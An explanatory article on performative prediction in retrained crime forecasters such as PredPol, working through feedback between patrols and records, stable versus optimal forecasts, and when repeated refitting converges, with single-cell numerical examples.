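# Performative stability and performative optimality in retrained crime forecasters

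## How a crime forecaster comes to be refit on data it has influenced

A crime forecaster is software that estimates the risk of crime in each small area of a city over a short period, such as one police shift. Police departments use the estimates to decide where to send patrols. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* defines predictive policing as the use of analytical techniques to identify likely places, times or people for police intervention. Crime forecasters are the place-based form of predictive policing. The person-based form, which forecasts the behavior of individuals, is a separate technology.

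Unlike a weather forecast, a crime forecast can change the outcome when people act on it. Officers go where the software predicts crime, and their presence affects both what happens there and what the police record. If the software is then refit on those records, it learns partly from the effects of its own earlier forecasts. Machine learning researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes "performative," and they distinguish stable forecasts from optimal ones. A stable forecast is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so refitting the model changes nothing. An optimal forecast has the lowest error of any available forecast when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce. The two can differ, and neither guarantees less crime.

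### The deployment cycle

PredPol is the best-known crime forecaster. Professors at UCLA derived it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011, according to The Markup, a news organization that later analyzed 5.9 million of PredPol's predictions for 38 US cities and counties. The software divides a jurisdiction into square cells of 500 by 500 feet, each about the size of a city block.

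Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. The police department there keeps a record of past incidents, each with a time, a location and a type. The software uses that record to compute a risk score for every cell for the coming shift. It flags the 24 highest-scoring cells in each police district, and officers receive a map of them. PredPol advised spending about six minutes of each hour in flagged cells. In this jurisdiction, patrols had instructions to go there in their down time between calls and to patrol as they normally would. During the shift, residents report some crimes and officers come across others. The department adds these to its records, and the software uses the longer record for its next forecasts.

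The numbers vary from place to place. In a trial that the Los Angeles police ran between 2011 and 2013, each of three divisions got 20 cells a day, as Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, describe. (Brantingham and Mohler were among PredPol's founders.)

The least documented step is the patrol. A flagged cell can affect the records only if officers go there. In the Los Angeles trial, officers logged their arrivals and departures on their car computers, so the researchers could add up the minutes. Logs from everyday use are hard to get. The Markup filed more than 100 public records requests, and only one department supplied more than a few days of data on when officers responded to predictions. Those entries were so sparse that the reporters doubted their accuracy. For most departments, then, outsiders cannot tell how closely patrols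 followed the forecasts.

### PredPol's formula

For each cell, PredPol computes a rate of incidents:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the predicted rate of incidents at time t, and μ is the cell's constant background rate. The sum runs over the cell's past incidents, with tᵢ the time of incident i. Each past incident raises the rate by θω at first, and this increase then decays exponentially at a rate set by ω. The increase from one incident adds up to θ over all later time, so in the model θ is the expected number of further incidents that each incident directly triggers. A burglary is treated as making another burglary nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks.

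Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately raises the rate to 0.05. The rate falls to about 0.035 after a week and is almost back to the background rate after a month.

(The letter θ has another use in the theory of performative prediction, where it stands for all of a model's parameters together. For PredPol, that would mean the background rates of all the cells plus the two numbers that PredPol calls θ and ω.)

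The model is fitted only to the times and places of incidents. The type of crime only determines which incidents are included. The Los Angeles trial used burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles. The department that Jabri studied used assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, car break-ins and calls about shots fired, and added residential and commercial burglary in November 2019. The formula contains no demographic information and no term for where the police were. If patrols halve the burglaries in a cell, the model cannot distinguish that cell from one that would have had fewer burglaries anyway.

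New records affect the forecast in two ways. A new incident joins the sum at once and raises its cell's score for the following days, even if μ, θ and ω stay the same. The software also re-estimates those parameters from time to time, which is called refitting. It uses expectation-maximization, which searches for the values that make the recorded incidents most probable. According to Jabri, the suggested window of data is 365 days, so after a year of continuous use, every incident in the window occurred while the software was directing patrols.

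### Reported and discovered incidents

This data covers only recorded crime, and an offense can enter the records in more than one way. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish reported incidents, which residents bring to the police (for example, by calling 911), from discovered incidents, which officers observe because they were sent to the area. They point out that PredPol in effect predicts where reported or discovered incidents will happen, rather than where crime will happen.

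The gap between actual and recorded crime can be large. The 2025 *Form 10-K* of SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, cites a 2016 study suggesting that residents do not report about 80% of the gunshots its sensors pick up. The company has an interest in that figure, which also depends on the sensors being right. But some gap is to be expected, and its size should depend on the offense, since the owner of a stolen car has good reason to call the police and the parties to a drug sale do not.

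Ensign and colleagues distinguish between incidents that residents report and incidents that officers discover. Let r be the rate at which residents report incidents in an area, and d the rate at which officers discover them when present. The data weights the two kinds by w_r and w_d, which add up to 1. An area that officers visit then generates records at the rate w_d·d + w_r·r, and an unvisited area at the rate w_r·r. If both rates are 0.10 and both weights are one half, the visited area shows a rate of 0.10 and the unvisited one 0.05, although both have the same amount of crime. A forecaster that learns from such data can keep sending police back to the same places regardless of the true crime rate.

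Brantingham and colleagues, who include PredPol's founders, reply that most place-based systems use crimes reported mainly by the public, such as robbery, burglary and assault, so any self-reinforcement would be towards places where residents are calling for help. This is a good answer to the worry about discovered incidents, at least where departments do leave drug offenses and other discretionary arrests out of the data. But the data still depend on the forecasts, because patrols are meant to prevent burglaries, and nobody reports a burglary that a patrol has prevented. The arithmetic above also leaves out this effect, because it treats r as unaffected by patrols.

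### Deterrence and detection

There are thus two ways for a forecast to change the records, and they push in opposite directions.

The first is deterrence. Visible police raise the perceived chance of arrest, so some people who would have committed an offense do not, and recorded crime falls because actual crime has fallen. According to Brantingham and colleagues, research on hot spot policing, which concentrates patrols on a few high-crime places, suggests that this effect lasts for some time after officers leave and spreads to nearby areas. They add that police can also prevent crime more directly, by stopping or arresting people who would otherwise have offended, which has much the same effect on the records.

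The second is detection. Officers in a cell notice offenses that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so recorded crime rises even though actual crime does not. This matters most for low-level offenses, where officers have a lot of discretion. Jabri found signs of both effects in the same city. Serious crime fell and, less certainly, recorded traffic incidents rose. Jabri concluded that the direction of the feedback depends on which crime types go into the forecast.

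Patrols can reduce crime and increase recorded crime at the same time. In a hypothetical cell with 20 offenses a month, residents report 8. After the software flags the cell, patrols prevent 5 offenses, leaving 15. Residents report 6 of those, and officers discover another 4. Crime has fallen by a quarter, while recorded crime has risen by a quarter, from 8 to 10. A forecaster refit only on recorded totals will raise its estimate for the cell. With fewer discoveries or more prevention, the same forecaster could have lowered it.

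### Place-based forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Almost sixty US cities used PredPol as of 2015, but Los Angeles, its most prominent customer, stopped in April 2020. The company dropped the PredPol name in 2021 and became Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking moved to buy it. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023) and the digital rights group EFF criticized the deal. EFF noted that SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, the other major forecasting product, in 2018.

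SoundThinking now sells a patrol tool called ResourceRouter. It combines past crime data with information such as weather, events and the locations of liquor establishments, and SoundThinking says the patrol plans change with each shift and update daily. The company has responded to some of the criticism of PredPol. *Smarter Patrol Starts Here*, a SoundThinking publication, says that ResourceRouter forecasts serious crimes and does not model misdemeanors. SoundThinking also says that the tool uses no arrest data and limits how long and how often officers patrol the same spot. These choices should reduce the role of detection. Patrols can still affect the data by deterring crime, which is the tool's selling point. The SoundThinking annual report says that a short visit, often 15 minutes, can deter crime for hours. The number of ResourceRouter customers more than doubled in 2024, according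 to a SoundThinking press release that names the South Bend and East Chicago police as users but gives no total.

In February 2026 the University of South Florida and the Sarasota police began piloting an AI system that forecasts crime patterns and helps place patrols, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report. The same report describes PoliceAI, a British government center launched in June 2026 with £75 million over three years to develop and test AI for police in England and Wales, though its early examples concern investigations rather than forecasts. Legal limits on place-based systems are patchy. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, and some other US cities have passed restrictions. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling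 or personality traits. Because that prohibition concerns predictions about people, it generally doesn't cover a forecast about a city block.

### Loss, squared error and calibration

A loss is a number that measures how far a forecast was from what the records later showed, so a lower loss means a better forecast. Fitting a model means choosing the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the available data.

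A common way to score a forecast is squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the forecast for a cell is 0.2 incidents in a week. The squared error is 0.04 if there are no incidents that week and 0.64 if there is one. If the cell records one incident in a fifth of all weeks and none in the rest, the forecast of 0.2 has an average squared error of 0.16. No other fixed forecast does better. A forecast of 0.1, for example, averages 0.17, and a forecast of 0.5 averages 0.25.

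This holds in general. If f is the forecast and m is the average outcome, then

average squared error = (f − m)² + variance,

where the variance measures how much the outcomes scatter around their average. The best forecast is therefore the average itself, which makes the first part zero. The 0.16 that remains in the example is all variance. PredPol's own fitting procedure uses a different loss, based on how probable the model makes the recorded incidents, but for a single rate that loss also reaches its minimum at the average. In an ordinary forecasting problem the variance is a fact about the world, and the forecaster can do nothing about it. A crime forecaster is in a different position, because its forecasts move patrols, and the patrols can change both the average and the variance.

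Calibration is a weaker standard. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each value it forecasts, the average number of recorded incidents equals that value. For example, across all the cells and weeks for which it forecast 0.2 incidents, the records show an average of 0.2 incidents per cell per week. A calibrated forecast may still be useless for directing patrols, since a forecaster that gave every cell the citywide average would be calibrated.

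Both standards compare forecasts with records. Two cells might each have 20 offenses a month, with heavy patrols leading to 10 recorded incidents in one and light patrols leading to 5 in the other. Forecasts of 10 and 5 would be perfectly calibrated and have the lowest possible squared error on those records, but they would make the heavily patrolled cell look twice as dangerous even though both cells have the same number of offenses.

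## Stable and optimal forecasts, worked out for a single cell

Squared error and calibration both compare a forecast with the records, as if the forecast had no part in producing them. Social scientists noticed long ago that this assumption fails for many forecasts about people. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumor that it is failing. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. A footnote covers the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy," which changes people's behavior so that it does not come true. Detection helps to make a crime forecast true, while deterrence helps to make it false.

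Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds to Merton's definition the condition that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand the cause and think the belief simply reflected the facts. A police department would meet this condition if it took high recorded crime in a heavily patrolled cell as proof that the forecast had been right all along.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast can still be correct when people react to it. They concluded that it can, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why with a drawing. Put the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal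 somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast. (There are limits to this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data.)

A forecast on the diagonal comes true, but a different forecast might have had a lower error. The theory of performative prediction treats coming true and having the lowest error as separate properties.

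### The distribution map and performative risk

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from one fixed source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces that source with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that will appear if someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The paper's examples include crime location forecasts.

The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

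PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In this formula, ℓ is the loss and z is one data point, such as a cell's features and whether the records show a crime there that week. The model's parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution map, whereas in ordinary risk they appear only in the loss.

It is often useful to separate the two roles. The decoupled risk uses one model to produce the data and scores another model on it:

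DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ)

When an analyst tests a new crime forecaster on last year's records, the test measures how well it fits data collected while patrols followed the old forecaster. It does not measure how well the new forecaster would do in use.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the distribution map in the basic theory has no memory, so the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This is a strong assumption for crime, because a patrol can keep deterring crime after it ends. It is more plausible if D(θ) describes the records after a department has used the same model for a long time.

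The doctoral thesis *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo Silva, 2023) distinguishes problems where the model affects only the outcomes from problems where it also affects the inputs. PredPol is the second kind, because its inputs are past incidents. The example below has no inputs, which keeps the mathematics simple.

### Definitions of the two end states

Perdomo and colleagues define a stable model, θ_S, as one that minimizes the risk on the data it produces itself:

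DPR(θ_S, θ_S) ≤ DPR(θ_S, θ) for every θ

They define an optimal model, θ_O, as one that minimizes the performative risk:

PR(θ_O) ≤ PR(θ) for every θ

A department could test for stability by keeping its patrols as they are, collecting the records, and checking whether any other model fits them better. To test for optimality, it would have to know what the records would look like under every other model, because each model is scored on the records produced when it is in use.

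By definition, an optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one. Neither property implies the other. A stable model is the best fit to the records it leads to, but a different model might lead to records that are easier to predict. An optimal model has the lowest risk when each model is scored on the records it leads to, but some other model may fit the optimal model's records better. In that case, refitting would replace the optimal model.

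A stable model may not exist. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen otherwise. A cell would behave this way if patrols went there only when the forecast reached one half, and always prevented a crime that was certain without them. No forecast matches the outcome it causes, so none is stable. There is still an optimal forecast of one half, with a squared error of 0.25.

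### The biased coin

The standard example of the difference is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each toss comes with a feature x, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts that the probability of heads is ½ + θx, and the actual probability is ½ + μx + εθx. The number μ is the bias that the coin would have anyway, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. With squared error as the loss, Perdomo and colleagues find one stable and one optimal value:

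θ_S = μ/(1 − ε)  and  θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε)

The stable and optimal models are the same only if ε = 0. Suppose that μ and ε are both 0.2 and that x = +1. The stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The optimal model still has the lower squared error, 0.183 against 0.188.

### A cell where patrols deter crime

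The same calculation works for a crime forecast. The example below adapts the biased coin to a single cell, using invented numbers.

Each week, the cell has either one crime or none. The forecast θ is the probability that the software gives for a crime, so the model has a single parameter, which is the forecast itself. The department assigns patrol time in proportion to θ. The actual probability of a crime is then

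q = b + κθ

where b is the probability if the forecast is zero and no extra patrols come. The response strength κ is the change in q per unit of forecast. It is negative if patrols deter crime. If patrols instead lead to more discovered incidents, κ is positive and q refers to recorded crime only. In this example patrols deter, and residents report every crime, so recorded and actual crime are the same.

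**The stable forecast.** Refitting on records in which a crime occurs with probability q gives a new forecast of q, because the average outcome minimizes squared error. A forecast is therefore stable if θ = q, which means θ = b + κθ. Solving for θ gives

θ_S = b/(1 − κ)

**The optimal forecast.** The average squared error of the forecast θ is (1 − θ)² in weeks with a crime and θ² in the others, which comes to θ² − 2θq + q overall. Replacing q with b + κθ gives the performative risk:

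PR(θ) = b + (κ − 2b)θ + (1 − 2κ)θ²

If κ is below ½, this is a parabola that opens upwards, and its lowest point is at

θ_O = (2b − κ)/(2(1 − 2κ))

as long as that value lies between 0 and 1. If it lies outside, the best forecast is 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The results are the coin's results in a different form. Measured as distances from one half, the two forecasts are again μ/(1 − ε) and μ/(1 − 2ε), with ε = κ and μ = b + κ/2 − ½.

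Now let b = 0.2 and κ = −0.3. Without extra patrols there is a crime in 20% of weeks, and each additional 10 percentage points of forecast bring enough patrols to lower that by 3 points. (The straight line can hold only up to a forecast of two thirds, where crime reaches zero. Both solutions are well below that.)

The stable forecast is 0.2/1.3, or about 0.154. Crime then occurs in 15.4% of weeks, exactly as forecast, and the squared error is 0.130. The optimal forecast is 0.7/3.2, or about 0.219. With the additional patrols that this brings, crime occurs in only 13.4% of weeks. The optimal forecast therefore overstates the risk of crime by more than 60%, but its squared error is lower, at 0.123. (Here the optimum also means less crime than the stable forecast, but in other cells the lowest error can require more.)

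The decoupled risk shows why a department would be unlikely to find this forecast in its records:

| Source of the records | Error of the stable forecast (0.154) | Error of the optimal forecast (0.219) |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow the stable forecast | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| Patrols follow the optimal forecast | 0.117 | 0.123 |

The stable forecast has the lower error in each row, so an analyst who compared the two forecasts on the same records would always choose it, whichever forecast had produced those records. But the optimal forecast has the lower performative risk, at 0.123 (bottom right) compared with 0.130 (top left) for the stable forecast.

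Refitting would also move a department away from the optimal forecast if it started there. The best fit to the new records is 0.134, with an error of 0.116 on those records. But once the department deploys this lower forecast, it patrols less, and the share of weeks with crime rises to about 16%. The error is then 0.135, higher than that of either the stable or the optimal forecast.

### Miscalibration and unpredictability

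The optimal forecast can be wrong about the crime rate and still have the lowest error, because the gap between forecast and average is only one part of squared error. The other part is the variance. For an event that either happens or does not, the two add up to

(θ − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the miscalibration. The second is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the event's probability. It peaks at 0.25 when q is one half and falls to zero as the event becomes impossible or certain.

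The stable forecast has no miscalibration, so all of its 0.130 is unpredictability. The optimal forecast has 0.007 of miscalibration and 0.116 of unpredictability. It is less accurate about the crime rate, but it leads to a crime rate that is easier to predict.

Refitting lowers only the miscalibration. The records used to fit a model cover past weeks, so q is fixed and the analyst can adjust only the gap between θ and q. Deploying the new model then changes q, but the fitting procedure does not account for this, so the unpredictability may go up or down. In this cell, it goes up. Suppose the department starts with a forecast of 0.2, fitted to records from before the extra patrols. In use, that forecast has a squared error of 0.124, almost as low as the optimum. Refitting eventually brings the department to the stable forecast, which is calibrated but has a higher squared error of 0.130.

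An optimizer that compares models by performative risk can lower both parts, because it also counts the effect of θ on q. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar split for any loss, writing the performative risk of a new model as its risk on the current data plus the change in risk from moving the data. They call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the second "steering." In this cell, moving from the stable to the optimal forecast raises the first term by 0.004, because the optimal forecast fits the current records less well. It lowers the second term by 0.011, for a net improvement of about 0.007.

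### Why the two forecasts rarely coincide

The stable and optimal forecasts differ for nearly any choice of numbers, not just those in the example. Starting from the stable forecast, a small change in θ adds very little miscalibration, because the gap is squared. In the example, a change of 0.01 adds less than 0.0002. The unpredictability changes roughly in proportion to the change in θ, here by about 0.002. A small enough step in the right direction therefore nearly always lowers the total.

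There are two exceptions. If κ is zero, the forecast has no influence and there is nothing to gain. If the stable forecast is exactly one half, unpredictability is at its peak and hardly changes with a small step in either direction. For any optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 in this example, the error about the crime rate is

θ − q = κ(θ − ½)

With the numbers above, this is −0.3 × (0.219 − 0.5), or 0.084. The error is larger when patrols have a stronger effect and when the forecast is further from one half. The second condition matters for crime forecasting because the probability of a crime in one small cell during one shift is usually far below one half.

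Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For squared error and any smooth response, the inaccuracy of the optimal forecast is at most the expression on the right, with κ as the steepest slope of the response. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never accurate. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models, so the figure is weak evidence of the size of the error in policing.

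Changing the loss does not solve the problem in general. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. But that guarantee normally assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an explicit statement of this assumption from 1956. Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that when forecasts do affect outcomes, proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

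For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find scoring rules that bring the optimal forecast as close to the truth as one likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are impractical because they must penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the optimal forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

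### How far apart they can be

If forecasts have only a weak effect on the data, the stable and optimal forecasts are close together. Perdomo and colleagues measure this effect by the sensitivity ε, an upper limit on how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. They prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data and γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. In the example cell, ε is 0.3, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the two forecasts must be within 0.3 of each other, and they are actually 0.065 apart.

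With stronger effects, this guarantee may be useless. For a cell with the same b of 0.2 but a κ of 0.6, patrols add many discovered incidents to the records. The stable forecast is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25. Because κ is above ½, the parabola now opens downwards. Its highest point is also at 0.5, so the only stable forecast is the worst available. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would each have an error of 0.20. Perdomo Silva gives a general construction in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk and the difference from the optimum can be arbitrarily large.

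Checking calibration would not reveal the problem, since a forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when records show a crime in half of all weeks. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster that passes a sufficiently broad set of calibration tests is also stable, but its error can be close to the highest possible. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is at most one half, and one percentage point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster that switches at random between one half and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated and has an error of about 0.25, while a constant forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.01.

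That example also has a sudden jump in the response, which is realistic for policing. PredPol flags a fixed number of cells, so only cells above the cutoff get extra patrols. The single-cell example uses a straight line, which leaves out this jump. Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts exist despite such jumps, but the forecaster may have to choose at random between several forecasts for the same cell.

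## When repeated refitting settles and when it does not

A police department does not look for a stable forecast by solving equations. It refits the model on recent records, patrols according to the new forecasts, and refits again. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. One round is

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ)

where G(θₜ) is the model with the lowest expected loss on data drawn from D(θₜ). A stable model is one that G leaves unchanged, but refitting does not always reach one, even where one exists.

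### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex. As a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the data or in the parameters, so a small change in one record cannot have an outsized effect on the fit.
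- The distribution map has sensitivity ε, so two models a distance r apart produce data that differ by at most εr. (The theorem measures this difference by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.)

If ε < γ/β, refitting converges from any starting point to a unique stable model. Convergence is linear, meaning that each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most ρ = εβ/γ < 1.

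The proof follows two models through one round of refitting. If they start a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most βεr at any given point. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, this difference can move the lowest point by at most βεr/γ. The two refitted models are therefore at most ρr apart, which is closer than before. A map that shrinks all distances in this way has exactly one fixed point, and repeated refitting converges to it from any starting model.

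The condition is easier to meet if the forecasts influence only some of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of each round's data comes from a source the model does not affect, ρ is multiplied by 1 − α.

### Why each condition is needed

Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail if any one of the conditions is missing.

Without strong convexity, repeated refitting can fail to settle however weak the feedback is. Suppose the outcome is y = εθ and the loss is βyθ, where ε and β are positive and θ must lie between −1 and 1. For any fixed y other than zero, the loss is a sloped straight line in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range. Any positive θ makes y positive, and the best fit is then −1. That makes y negative, and the best fit becomes 1. The model at θ = 0 is stable, but refitting from any other starting point alternates between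 −1 and 1 and never reaches it.

In the counterexample without smoothness, the loss has a sharp corner, so a small change in the data moves the best fit a long way. Refitting then alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) for any positive ε.

The counterexample for sensitivity uses squared error and the outcome y = 1 + εθ. If ε is 1, each refit adds 1 to the forecast and no stable model exists. If ε is above 1, a stable model exists, but refitting moves the forecast away from it without limit.

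### Refitting a single cell

The last counterexample has the same form as the single cell with crime rate b + κθ. Squared error has γ = β = 2, and the sensitivity is |κ|, so the theorem requires |κ| < 1. Each refit replaces θ with b + κθ, which multiplies the difference between the forecast and the stable forecast by κ.

| Response of the cell | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2, κ = −0.3 | 0.2, 0.14, 0.158, 0.1526, 0.1542 | Settles at 0.154 |
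| b = 0.2, κ = 0.6 | 0.2, 0.32, 0.392, 0.435, 0.461 | Settles at 0.5 |
| b = 0.5, κ = −1.2 | 0.25, 0.2, 0.26, 0.188, 0.274 | Swings grow |

With deterrence, the forecasts overshoot the stable forecast. A high forecast brings patrols, crime falls, the next forecast is too low, and the patrols thin out. With detection, the forecasts approach the stable forecast from one side. Refitting can settle on a bad forecast, as in the middle row, where it settles on 0.5, the worst available forecast for the cell. In the bottom row, 0.227 is a stable forecast, but refitting moves away from it until the forecast alternates between 0.5 and zero.

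κ is the extra patrol time per unit of forecast multiplied by the effect of that patrol time on recorded crime, so it depends on the department as well as on offenders. A department that moves a lot of patrol time in response to small differences between forecasts can therefore make refitting unstable, even if each patrol has only a modest effect.

In one cell, an analyst could find the stable forecast by algebra instead of refitting, but this gets much harder with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. The result holds even for squared error and a linear response.

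A penalty on large forecasts can restore convergence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the same linear response and adds δ times the squared forecast to the loss. The update becomes (b + κθ)/(1 + δ), which converges if |κ| < 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the forecast for the unstable cell settles at 0.156. But crime then occurs in 31% of weeks there, twice the forecast, because the penalty pulls the forecast down. An analyst who knows κ can correct for this. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that, in general, adding such penalties, usually called regularization, may remove the meaningful equilibria.

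Hardt also shows how to estimate κ from two successive refits. In the top row of the table, the forecast first falls by 0.06 and then rises by 0.018, so the ratio of the second change to the first gives an estimate of −0.3. The analyst can then calculate the stable forecast without waiting for refitting to reach it. This works only if b and κ stay the same between rounds and the records are good enough to measure such small changes.

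### Limited records and partial updates

In a single cell, the adjustments between refits are usually too small to distinguish from sampling noise. If crime occurs in about 15% of weeks, the share observed over one year has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The first adjustment in the table, from 0.2 to 0.14, is only 6 points. An analyst watching that cell could not tell whether refitting was settling, and would have to pool many similar cells to find out.

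Perdomo and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for limited data. It requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the previous limit, and guarantees only that the model will get close to the stable one and stay close. The number of records needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of variables in a record.

Repeated gradient descent takes one step towards a better fit in each round instead of refitting fully. In the single cell, this moves the forecast a fraction s of the distance from its old value to the new crime rate. The distance from the stable forecast is then multiplied by 1 − s(1 − κ). For the unstable cell with κ = −1.2, moving halfway gives a factor of −0.1, so the forecast settles quickly. Partial steps don't help if κ is above 1, because the new crime rate is then on the same side of the stable forecast as the old forecast, but further away.

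The general guarantee for gradient descent is stricter than the one for full refitting. With squared error, it requires ε below one half even for very small steps, yet the unstable cell settles with an ε of 1.2. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, gradient descent converged when feedback was weak, even though none of the values they tried met the condition. A forecaster that fails these conditions may therefore still settle.

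### Patrol cut-offs

The theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Crime forecasters that flag a fixed number of cells break this assumption, because a tiny change in scores can move a cell on or off the list.

Suppose crime occurs in a cell in 20% of weeks without patrols and in 10% with them, and patrols go there if the forecast is at least 0.15. A forecast of 0.2 brings patrols, and crime falls to 10%. Refitting gives 0.1, the patrols stop, and crime returns to 20%. Refitting gives 0.2 again, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable forecast exists, because the only possible crime rates are 0.1 and 0.2, and each of these forecasts leads to the other rate. The sensitivity is unlimited, because even the smallest increase that takes the forecast from below 0.15 to 0.15 lowers the crime rate by 10 percentage points.

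Over a full cycle, the average forecast and the average crime rate are both 15%, so comparing them would reveal no problem. A calibration check would reveal one, because every forecast of 20% is followed by a crime rate of 10%.

Ranking produces the same pattern without a fixed cut-off. Suppose a single patrol goes to whichever of two cells like this one ranks higher. The patrolled cell has less crime in the next round of records, so the patrol moves to the other cell, and then back again. This may be good policing, since the cells share the patrol equally, but the forecasts are always one round out of date.

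If patrols raise recorded crime from 10% to 20% instead, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.2 are both stable, and refitting keeps whichever one the department started with. Urn models of policing describe this kind of lock-in in more detail.

Such jumps are common where people act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off for extra help. In policing, the size of the jump depends on how closely officers follow the map. If they rarely visit flagged cells, the swings will be small, but the theorem still does not apply.

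### Long training windows

PredPol's suggested window of 365 days makes its parameters change slowly, because each new day replaces only one of the 365. With a linear response, a longer window lets the forecast settle for a wider range of κ. If the software refits every period on the last W periods, the forecast settles whenever κ is between −W and 1. A window of two periods is therefore enough for the unstable cell with κ = −1.2, but no window helps if κ is 1 or more. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports more generally that combining data from earlier rounds can beat the best convergence rate available to methods that use only the latest round.

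In the cell with a cut-off, a long window steadies the forecast but not the patrols. Suppose the software refits daily on the past 365 days, starting from a year without patrols, with no random variation. The forecast starts at 0.2 and falls as days with patrols enter the window. After 183 days it drops just below 0.15, and the patrols stop. The forecast stays there for another half-year, because the days entering and leaving the window are both days without patrols. When days with patrols start to leave the window, the forecast rises back to the cut-off, and patrols return for half a year. From then on the forecast hardly moves, but the cell alternates between six months with patrols and six months without. A 180-day window shortens each phase to about three months. If the department instead refits once a year on that year's records alone, the forecast jumps between 0.1 and 0.2.

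Noise in real records would break up such a regular cycle. A long training window steadies PredPol's parameters but not the temporary rise in a cell's score after each new incident.

A department could also keep all its records forever. The forecast in the cut-off cell would then settle at 0.15, with patrols eventually switching on and off almost daily, but it would settle slowly. With a linear response, the distance from the stable forecast shrinks roughly as t^−(1−κ) over t rounds, rather than by a constant factor each round. For κ = 0.6, reducing the distance to a tenth takes about 300 times as many rounds. Hardt finds the same kind of slowdown for language models trained on a growing pool that includes their own earlier output.

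### Crime that responds slowly

So far, we have assumed that crime adjusts to each new forecast within one round. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. This is closer to policing, where offenders may take time to notice a change.

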